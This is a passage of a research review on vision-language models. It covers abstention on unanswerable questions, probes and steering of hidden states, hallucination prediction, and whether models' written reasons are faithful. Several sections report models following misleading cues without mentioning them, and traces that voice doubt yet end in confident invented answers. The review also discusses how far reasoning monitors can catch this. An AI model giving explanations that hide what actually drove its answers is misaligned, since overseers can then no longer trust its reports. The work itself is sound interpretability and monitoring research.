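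How readily models abstain depends on what is missing. They detected flawed questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. On an earlier version of the benchmark, they abstained 41.4% of the time when asked which of two balls that entered a tunnel came out first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off. The guided prompt raised the first rate to 81.4% but the second to only 3.8%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that VLMs tend to abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory.

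Models seem especially likely to answer counting questions when the image is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from its questions, which is the situation that produces mirages. Gemma-4-31B declined 593 of 600 questions about consistency and spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions, and three other open models declined none.

### Decoding missing evidence from hidden states

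To look for an internal signal, the researchers trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states at 37 layers to separate answerable from unanswerable items. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of pair did this perfectly from the first layer onward. The researchers give this result no weight, because a video with a wall in it looks different from one without, so a probe could separate the items by detecting the wall rather than whether the question has an answer.

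They therefore trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another. The table shows AUROCs for six of the twelve combinations. The third column covers only the items that Qwen3-VL-8B answered when it should have abstained, and their answerable partners.

| Training → test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, wrongly answered items only | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
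| Walls → cut-off videos | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| Cut-off videos → walls | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.715 | 0.640 |
| Walls → false premises | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
| False premises → walls | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.674 | 0.801 |
| Unshown details → false premises | 0.693 | 0.744 | 0.964 | 0.868 |
| False premises → unshown details | 0.573 | 0.507 | 0.896 | 0.830 |

The scores in the third column are close to those in the second, so Qwen3-VL-8B's successful abstentions do not explain the result. The probes usually identified unanswerable items even when the model had confidently answered them. Gemma's scores fell somewhat more under the same restriction, by up to 0.11 when averaged over each type of transfer.

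### Detecting a wall or detecting missing evidence

A probe that only detects walls should fail on a video that stops early, so transfer between these two kinds of pair counts against the simplest version of the objection. But neither video shows the ball coming to rest, and a probe could detect that regardless of the question. Asking what colour the wall is would help test this, because the video with the wall still shows the answer. If the probe still indicated missing evidence, it would be detecting a feature of the video rather than a lack of evidence for the question asked.

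Transfer between the wall pairs and the false-premise pairs is a better test of whether the signal is general. The wall pairs differ only in the video and the false-premise pairs only in the question, so a probe that detected only walls or only odd wording would not transfer. Qwen3-VL-8B's transfer scores of 0.913 and 0.860 are therefore the study's best evidence for a general signal.

That evidence is less secure because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of the 37 layers for each combination, and because the wall videos differ so clearly from their partners that an unrelated direction might also separate them fairly well at some layer. The probe for false premises did best on walls at layer 2, which seems early for a model to have compared a question with a video. Training probes on shuffled labels, then choosing the best layer in the same way on the other kind of pair,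 would show how high a score chance alone can produce.

Qwen3-VL-8B's probe also did little better than chance when it was trained on questions with false premises and tested on questions about details the video doesn't show. Both kinds pair a flawed question with an intact video, so this transfer should have been among the easiest if the model had a single signal for unanswerable questions. The same transfer worked for Gemma and LLaVA, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.830.

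Unedited photographs provide a clearer test. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) first showed how badly shortcuts can affect abstention benchmarks. In one part of TUBench, where table cells had been blanked out to make questions unanswerable, a probe given only the image identified the unanswerable items with more than 99% accuracy. He and Chen then built a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the label away. On the remaining questions, probes given only the image or only the question were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

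He and Chen asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether each question could be answered, and found the direction in its hidden states that separated "yes" cases from "no" cases. When the model simply answered the questions, its states along this direction still separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Neither the image nor the question alone is enough to tell whether a question is answerable, so the model must have combined them.

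This still does not establish that the direction represents missing evidence. It might track how hard a question is, since unanswerable questions may resemble difficult ones. A comparison with hard questions that the photographs do answer would help test this. A second limitation is that another AI model verified which questions were unanswerable, though a manual check of 100 examples found the annotations 93% accurate.

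When asked to answer directly, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked whether the questions were answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. They also wrongly rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable questions, so part of the increase came from a greater readiness to say "no". Overall accuracy still rose from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones.

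### What steering changes

*TRAPSBench* tested whether the signal affects the answer by steering Qwen3-VL-8B at layer 20. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average states for unanswerable items and for their answerable partners. The study added this direction while the model responded to answerable items of another kind, where it should not abstain, and subtracted it on unanswerable ones. Each of the eight combinations used 50 pairs.

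With the guided prompt, adding the direction raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. With the standard prompt, adding the direction raised abstention only from 0% to 1%, while subtracting it still lowered abstention from 10% to 4%. So the direction affects whether the model abstains, but mainly when the prompt allows it to.

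The 54% is an average of very different results. The next table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on answerable items with the guided prompt and the strongest steering. Without steering, it abstained on 18% of the items from the cut-off pairs and none of those from the wall pairs.

| Source of the direction | Answerable items from cut-off pairs (%) | Answerable items from wall pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
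| Walls | 90 | 46 |
| Unshown details | 100 | 48 |
| Cut-off videos | 70 | 2 |
| False premises | 96 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that walls produce a general signal of missing evidence, while cut-off videos produce a narrower one. The right-hand column supports this, since directions from the cut-off scenes had almost no effect there. But every direction, including the one from false premises, worked much better in the left-hand column. Some of the apparent generality may arise because the model was already close to abstaining on the cut-off scenes. *TRAPSBench* used a simpler keyword check for the two figures where source and target match (46% and 70%), so small differences between these and the other figures mean little.

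The contrast between columns counters one version of the wall objection. The direction from unshown details comes from pairs with identical videos, so it can't encode a wall. Yet it made the model abstain on nearly half of the answerable items from the wall pairs. It might still encode a cautious writing style rather than a judgment about evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers interpret the failure of steering under the standard prompt as a gate that blocks abstention from reaching the output. A simpler explanation is that abstention started out far less likely under that prompt. With the guided prompt, steering raised the abstention rate from 11% to 54%, which multiplied the odds of abstaining (the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering) by about 9.5. If the chance of abstaining under the standard prompt were 0.1% before steering, the same multiplication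 would raise it to about 1%, the rate they observed. Measuring the model's logits for a phrase such as "I don't know" could show whether steering has the same effect under both prompts.

Results from the other models give little support for a gate. In LLaVA, steering raised abstention on answerable items to 50% or slightly more under both prompts. Gemma's results fell in between. Steering it with directions from standard-prompt runs raised abstention from 3% to 17% under the standard prompt and from 25% to 39% under the guided one. The researchers call this a partial gate, but the odds of abstaining rose about 6.6-fold under the standard prompt and only 1.9-fold under the guided one, so the standard prompt did not weaken the effect.

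How often Qwen3-VL-8B abstains also depends heavily on the set-up. In the steering experiment, it abstained on 76% of cut-off videos when given the guided prompt without steering. In the main evaluation, which had a newer set-up with revised questions, fewer frames and higher numerical precision, it abstained on 7.8%. Repeating the steering in the newer set-up would show whether the effect depends on the model already abstaining often.

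More importantly, steering strengthened the missing-evidence signal where the model should have answered and weakened it where the model should have abstained. This is a fair test of whether the signal affects the answers, but both changes make the answers worse. It does not test the prediction that matters most for monitoring, which is that strengthening the signal on unanswerable items would stop false answers without changing good ones.

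Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Dr. No*. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, they found features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6 had correctly abstained than when it had correctly answered. They strengthened these features and weakened those linked to answering, making larger changes on inputs where the abstention features were already active. On two benchmarks, this balanced answering and abstaining better than several methods that reject uncertain answers after the model has produced them. It worked best when the question did not fit the image or the answer options, and less well when the right option was simply missing. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls abstention, which fits the uneven transfer in Qwen3-VL-8B.

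Training can also make the answer depend on the signal. He and Chen first tried to make the hidden states during direct answering more like those during explicit judgment, which barely helped. They then trained the models to output a decision to answer or abstain before writing anything else. The share of correct decisions rose from 59.33% to 88.67% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The contrast suggests that the weak point was deciding whether to answer, although the training examples may also have taught the model to recognise missing evidence better.

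### Predicting a hallucination before the first word

A model may also carry signs that its answer will be wrong when the evidence is present. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in eight open VLMs before the models had written anything. It used 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE, HallusionBench and MathVista, and GPT-4 labeled each model's answers as hallucinated or not. Three human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97% of a sample of 200.

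They then trained small neural networks to predict the label from the vision encoder's output, the last visual token inside the language model, or the last position of the prompt. The last prompt position was the most informative in seven of the eight models, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 at the final layer. The encoder and the visual token averaged about 0.69. FastVLM-7B reached only 0.61 at the last prompt position and did slightly better from the visual token.

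These scores may overstate how much a model encodes about its own errors. Kogilathota and colleagues pooled the benchmarks and split the questions at random, so a probe could do well by recognising the types of question that models tend to get wrong. Their results by subject suggest that this happened to some extent. The average score across all eight models was 0.873 on the pooled questions, but it was lower within each of the eight subject areas. It was 0.863 for questions about attributes, 0.694 for knowledge and identity, and 0.456, slightly worse than chance, for time and video. The video questions also had the highest hallucination rate, 46.9%.

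If the probes were used as a warning system, they would stop many good answers. At the threshold that gave the best balance, the probe for Gemma-3-12B caught 70.8% of hallucinations, and 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 57.0% and 48.6%. Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, so the probes would probably perform worse on new questions.

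HALP shows that information about a coming error is often available at the position from which the model begins its answer. But the classifier that extracts this information was trained on 8,000 labelled answers, and the study does not test whether the VLM itself uses it.

### Reasoning that expresses doubt and then answers

When models reason in writing, some of their doubt is visible without a probe. For each of six models, *TRAPSBench* collected about 100 replies that answered an unanswerable item and used a language model to classify them. Between 87% and 99% of the replies invented something visual. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, described an object that entered from the right, hit the wall on the left at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, none of which was in the video.

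Among the models with reasoning traces, 17–24% of the traces contained doubts about the evidence, but the final answers were definite. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on whether doubt was present in 92% of cases. The classifier matched their labels in 89%. Open contradictions, in which a reply contains a statement that the answer is unknowable followed by an answer, were much rarer, at 0–9%. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier missed 8 of the 13 contradictions that the human annotators found.

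Reasoning made one model more likely to abstain on unanswerable items and another less likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of these items with reasoning and 34% without it. The large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 29% in its reasoning version and 38% in its ordinary one. Yet doubt appeared in 24% of its failures, the highest share of any model. The researchers conclude that Gemini abstains when it expresses doubt, while Qwen answers anyway.

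The doubt rates can't support that conclusion, because they come only from failures. Suppose a model's traces contain doubt on 50 of 100 unanswerable items, and the model abstains on 40 of those 50. It answers the other 60 items, and 10 of those answers, or 17%, follow a doubt. Another model's traces contain doubt on 20 of the 100 items, but it never abstains, so 20% of its answers follow a doubt. The rates are similar even though the first model abstains after 80% of its doubts and the second never does. A fair comparison would also need the traces that ended in abstention and traces for answerable videos, since doubt isn't a useful signal if it appears on every item.

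### Tracking where information came from

A model that writes "the ball bounces off the wall" in its reasoning may later treat the bounce as part of its visual input. People avoid such mistakes through *reality monitoring*, the ability to tell whether a memory came from the outside world or their own imagination. Reality monitoring differs from Schnider's reality filtering, which concerns whether a memory applies to the present.

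*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this ability in six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, using only words. The user supplied both words in some pairs of related words, and the model had to make up the second word in others. The models then said whether each second word had come from the user or themselves, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

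When the test followed immediately, every model recognised its own words every time. When it came after a block of 10 or 20 pairs in the same conversation, the models correctly attributed 66.4% of the user's words and 47.6% of their own. Without feedback, most models could hardly distinguish the two sources and tended to credit the user, so the higher score for the user's words does not mean that they remembered those words better. One version of Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception and distinguished the sources well.

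After the delay, confidence did little to separate right judgments from wrong ones, as the average ratings for both were almost identical. Telling Llama 3.3 70B after each judgment whether it had been right improved its ability to tell the sources apart in the shorter runs, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, meaning that wrong judgments tended to come with more confidence than right ones. Part of this came from a difference in its confidence about the two sources, since its confidence became more informative when only the user's words were counted.

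The study measured only behaviour, in a task without images, so it does not show that VLMs confuse invented observations with real ones. It does give a reason to test for this in long reasoning traces, where the model's own claims accumulate alongside the visual tokens. It also shows that accuracy can improve while a model's stated confidence becomes misleading, which makes stated confidence a poor substitute for the signals that probes detect.

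### A failure of control more than of feeling

In Gilboa and Moscovitch's theory, a rapid feeling of rightness comes before a slower check, and a control process then determines whether the person acts on the memory or withholds it. *Retrieval, Monitoring, and Control Processes*, a brain-imaging study of healthy people, separated this last step from the others. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and kept the same score if they withheld an answer. Answering and withholding produced partly different brain activity, and the activity for answering resembled that for judging confidence.

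A VLM may answer unanswerable questions even though its hidden states distinguish them from answerable ones. This looks more like a faulty control process in a person than a loss of the feeling of rightness, because the missing evidence changes the model's internal state without leading it to withhold the answer. The closest match to such a fault is a reasoning trace that expresses doubt but still ends in an answer.

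*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that most confabulating patients, by contrast, tell their stories with conviction. Triviño and colleagues suggest that competing memories normally create uncertainty, which triggers the controlled checks. They argue that this uncertainty does not arise in confabulators, so the checks are not triggered. If they are right, the patients' problem begins earlier than the models' problem seems to.

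The comparison depends on treating a decodable signal as monitoring. This is generous, because a model may encode a difference between two kinds of input without checking anything. Steering along the direction changes how often models abstain, which makes that possibility less likely but does not show that models normally use the direction.

The guided prompt provides another check on the control process, which should make abstention selective if it works. On the wall videos, the prompt raised correct abstentions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a low reasoning budget, from 21.9% to 88.9%, while false ones rose only from 3.5% to 7.4%. In Gemma 4 E4B, correct abstentions rose from 11.7% to 58.4%, but false ones rose from 4.3% to 35.8%. Gemma's odds of abstaining grew about elevenfold where it should have abstained and about twelvefold where it should not have. The prompt seems to have led Gemini to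 use a distinction it could already make. Gemma became more likely to abstain in general, even though probes can separate the two kinds of video in its hidden states.

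## Whether the reasons a model states are the reasons it answered

A reasoning trace can express doubt and still end in a definite answer, so what a model writes in its reasoning can differ from what it answers. The same can happen in people, most clearly in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment that Gazzaniga and LeDoux described in 1978. A patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw, while the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When the patient pointed to matching pictures, the right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. The patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

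Both choices made sense, because the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, had seen snow. The left hemisphere had seen only the claw and the left hand's choice of a shovel, and it produced a reason that fitted both. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such reasons the *interpreter*.

Healthy people do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain those judgments using context and general beliefs about how people decide. Smith and Miller objected a year later that the evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, a comparison that cannot show what any one person had access to. Later experiments on *choice blindness* avoided this problem by recording each person's choice. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes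 secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

The split-brain patient's choice of the shovel is a better example of accurate perception with a confabulated interpretation than any of the memory disorder cases. HW and the woman with the baby had wrong or outdated information in mind. The split-brain patient correctly perceived the snow and acted on it, and only the explanation was false.

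The same network produces a VLM's answer and its explanation, and the words of the explanation can attend to the visual tokens and to the position that produced the answer. The split-brain patient had a more complete separation, in which one hemisphere chose the answer and the other explained it without access to the evidence behind it. A VLM has a partial barrier because each layer can read earlier positions only at its own depth, so the early layers that process the next word can't use what the late layers computed while answering. They receive only the word that computation produced, much as the patient's left hemisphere received only the sight of the shovel. Order also matters, because the patient acted first and explained afterwards, whereas a model that reasons before answering may actually use the reasons it writes.

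### Inserting a misleading hint

Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention the cue.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested models on 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. They added cues that favoured the right answer in one version of a question and the wrong answer in another. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option. Others were in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. GPT-4.1 judged whether the models' explanations acknowledged the cue. Explanations from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning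 acknowledged it far more often than those from other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models' explanations mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box.

Models may cite the influences that seem reasonable, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. When classifying birds as land or water birds, every model often cited the background as a reason. When judging whether celebrities had blond hair, none cited gender as a reason, although many mentioned it. Smith and Miller's objection applies here too. The models were less accurate when gender suggested the wrong answer, but this does not show which answers gender affected, so some explanations that did not cite it as a reason may have been accurate.

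Repeated sampling helps with this problem. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question with a hint and ten without. If a model picks option B in one of ten runs without the hint and seven of ten with it, the hint accounts for about six of the seven B answers, although ten runs give only a rough estimate.

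The questions were mathematics problems printed entirely inside an image, so the hint was the only text that suggested an answer. A second model then read the reasoning to detect the hint's influence. When told that there might be a hint, the second model did better with models trained to reason, which referred to hints more openly, than with the others. It did worse with them when asked only whether a model had relied on text or on the image, because their long, fluent reasoning made the hint look like something they had read from the diagram. The other models wrote shorter explanations that more visibly contradicted the image. The second, harder task is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows which misleading cue to look for.

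### More mentions of the cue, but no more resistance

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show why counting acknowledgments is not enough. They added marks pointing to a wrong colour to 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The model followed the marks in 44 cases and did not mention them in 40 of those explanations. In one case, it called a purple polygon red and explained its answer as if it had seen that colour.

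Adding a misleading text hint to the marks made the model slightly easier to mislead, raising the number of errors to 49. Its explanations became more open, and the number of errors with no mention of either cue fell to six. Many explanations were still incomplete, since 35 of the 49 mentioned only the text. In 40 matched pictures, asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues left no errors without a mention of the cues, but the model still followed them in 39 pictures.

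The researchers also ran small tests of commercial models with both kinds of cue. BLINK, in the table, is a benchmark they used for questions about art style and visual similarity.

| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | BLINK | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
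| Claude Haiku 5.5 | BLINK | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that some commercial models from late 2026 still follow cues without mentioning them. On recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna never followed the cues and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 2 of 49 cases, so how often models follow cues depends heavily on the task.

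It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-VL still encoded purple when it answered "red". A text hint that follows the image can't change the visual tokens, so any information they held about purple must still be there. Marks inside the image could change the tokens, and the researchers did not probe for the polygon's true colour. The model had also answered correctly on only 50 of the original 100 pictures, with five options each, so perhaps a dozen of those answers were lucky guesses.

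*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests of text-only models that written reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. The hint might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The explanation would be incomplete, but the steps it gives would have helped produce the answer.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested how much a model's reasoning contributes to its answers. They asked Qwen2.5-VL questions about 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, and varied the text they gave it before it answered. Given its own misled reasoning, the model got three right. Given reasoning from a run without the cues, it got 30 right, and given only the answer from that run, it got 38. When the researchers removed the answer from the reasoning produced without cues, the model got only one right. The reasoning therefore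 seems to have helped mainly by naming an answer. However, what remained after the answer was removed was mostly generic strategies, so the test does not show that detailed visual reasoning would be useless.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied models whose reasoning mixes text with visual information. Corrupting the visual parts hardly changed the models' answers, while altering the text changed them considerably. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded the models for including visual information whether or not it was correct.

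### Editing the evidence that a model cites

A hint test can reveal a cause that the explanation left out. To test a cause that the explanation includes, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit the picture:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it identifies a racket by its strings.
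2. A language model extracts up to two visual details that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes each detail, such as replacing the strings with a solid surface, and software checks that most of the change falls in the right place.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a judge model decides whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited picture.

A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres, so the answer can stay the same, but the new explanation must not cite the headlights. A response scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation pass, and 0 otherwise. On 300 image–question pairs, six VLMs had average scores between 0.44 and 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. When two people independently scored 100 of Gemini's responses, they agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those. The score still depends on the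 choice of judge, as Gemini's fell to about 0.54 when GPT-5.2 extracted the details and judged the responses.

A failure can have more than one cause. If the model still mentions strings after they have been removed from the picture, it may never have based its answer on them, or it may have relied on real strings in the first picture and then misperceived the second. Its new explanation is false either way, but its original one may have been accurate. Ding and colleagues treat failures as behavioural evidence of a gap and say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

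### Diagnosing errors from written reasoning

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, use reasoning traces to locate the stage at which an error occurs. They start from an ideal in which the image determines the written evidence and the evidence alone determines the answer. Three measures then describe each response:

- *Perceptual entropy* compares the probabilities of words from a "factual" list and an "uncertain" list as the model writes its evidence. It is high when neither list clearly dominates.
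- *Inferential conflict* measures how much the image still adds to the answer once the evidence is written: log P(answer | image, evidence) − log P(answer | evidence, no image).
- *Decision entropy* is high when the model is torn between "yes" and "no".

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the values of these measures on correct answers, then treated unusual combinations of values as likely hallucinations. On the hardest part of POPE, the detector's AUROC was 0.91 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.95 for Idefics2, but 0.78 for Qwen2-VL and 0.80 for a DeepSeek model. The detector averaged 0.86, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on labelled hallucinations.

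In the main example, Idefics2 wrote that a picture showed a parked motorcycle when there was none, then correctly answered that there was no motorcycle. The conflict score was very high, meaning that the image made "no" much more likely than the written evidence did. As in the shovel case, the response was correct and the account was false, but here the account also contradicted the response.

The measures work less well for diagnosis. Perceptual entropy detects uncertain wording, which need not reflect uncertain perception. It was higher for captions with hallucinated objects in all four models, but it can't show whether the model failed to encode something or encoded it and misreported it. High conflict is also ambiguous. A model might write something true but vague, such as "this is a street", and then answer correctly from the image. Xiong and colleagues would count the image's extra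 contribution as a logical failure, even though the answer is well grounded.

More seriously, the method can miss a fluent confabulation. Suppose a model encodes a red traffic light, writes "the bottom lamp is lit" without hesitation and answers "yes" when asked if the light is green. If the probability of "yes" is 99% with the image and 98% without it, conflict is only about 0.01 and decision entropy is also low, so all three measures look normal. Xiong and colleagues found many such "confident lies" in Qwen2-VL and the DeepSeek model, which helps explain the lower scores.

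A reasoning trace has been compared to a contrast agent, the substance that makes blood vessels visible in a medical scan. But a contrast agent works because it follows the blood, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, mostly from text models, that a trace may not follow the model's computation. They require the steps of a faithful explanation to affect the answer, the answer to depend on those steps, and the explanation to include every critical cause. They also expect the steps to meet the relevant standards of reasoning. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with internal features that work like a lookup table, but described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

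Asking for reasons can also change how the answer is produced. A review of 94 studies of people, cited by Šekrst and Geld, found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance. Something similar may happen in VLMs. Asking Qwen2.5-VL for evidence before it answered raised its rate of cue-following on recoloured photographs from 83.1% to 95.4%.

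A trace is probably more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be a necessary part of the computation in hard tasks. In the card puzzles, for instance, Qwen3-VL-8B found far more valid sets when it could write out its reasoning. But answering whether a picture contains a motorcycle requires little or no written reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that models often favoured their final answer before writing any reasoning or within the first few steps. In tests that cut the reasoning short, later steps helped reasoning-trained models with mathematics but made little difference on easier science questions. POPE, the main test in *Anatomy of a Lie*, uses questions like the one about the motorcycle, where a trace is therefore least likely to show how the model reached its answer.

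Checking a model's reasoning trace against the image does not show whether the model answered for the reasons it states. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) calls reasoning visually faithful if its perceptual steps match the image, and found only a weak link between this faithfulness and a correct final answer. A step can match the image and still have played no part in the answer. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, calls the missing connection a *basing relation*, which requires the action to be based on the explanation.

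### Putting hidden states into words

Another approach is to translate the hidden states into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2026 with *natural language autoencoders*, which use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word's vector and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor match the original closely. In three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured roughly 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

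Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that a description identifies a state, not that it correctly explains what the state does. Suppose the verbaliser writes, "A red traffic light, which the model is using to choose its answer." The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the words "red traffic light" alone. The rest of the sentence affects the score only as far as it changes the rebuilt vector, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one.

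The developers' tests partly support this. Removing true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, so accuracy helps. But removing a false claim on a related subject did more harm than removing an unrelated false one, so a false claim could still help if its subject was close. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The verbaliser is a language model that receives one stored vector and none of the steps that produced or used it, so it may confabulate as the left hemisphere does.

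The developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. In one check, a description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the state from each version and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This steering result, rather than the quality of the description, is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme.

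Šekrst and Geld worry most about claims that nobody can check independently, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. Claims about pictures are easier to test because researchers control the image. Suppose a verbaliser describes the model's state just before a wrong answer as "a red light, overruled because the cars are moving". Researchers could run the model on matching photographs of red and green lights to test whether the state encodes red, and replace the activations to test whether the state affects the answer. Testing the stated reason would require changing whether the cars appear to be moving.
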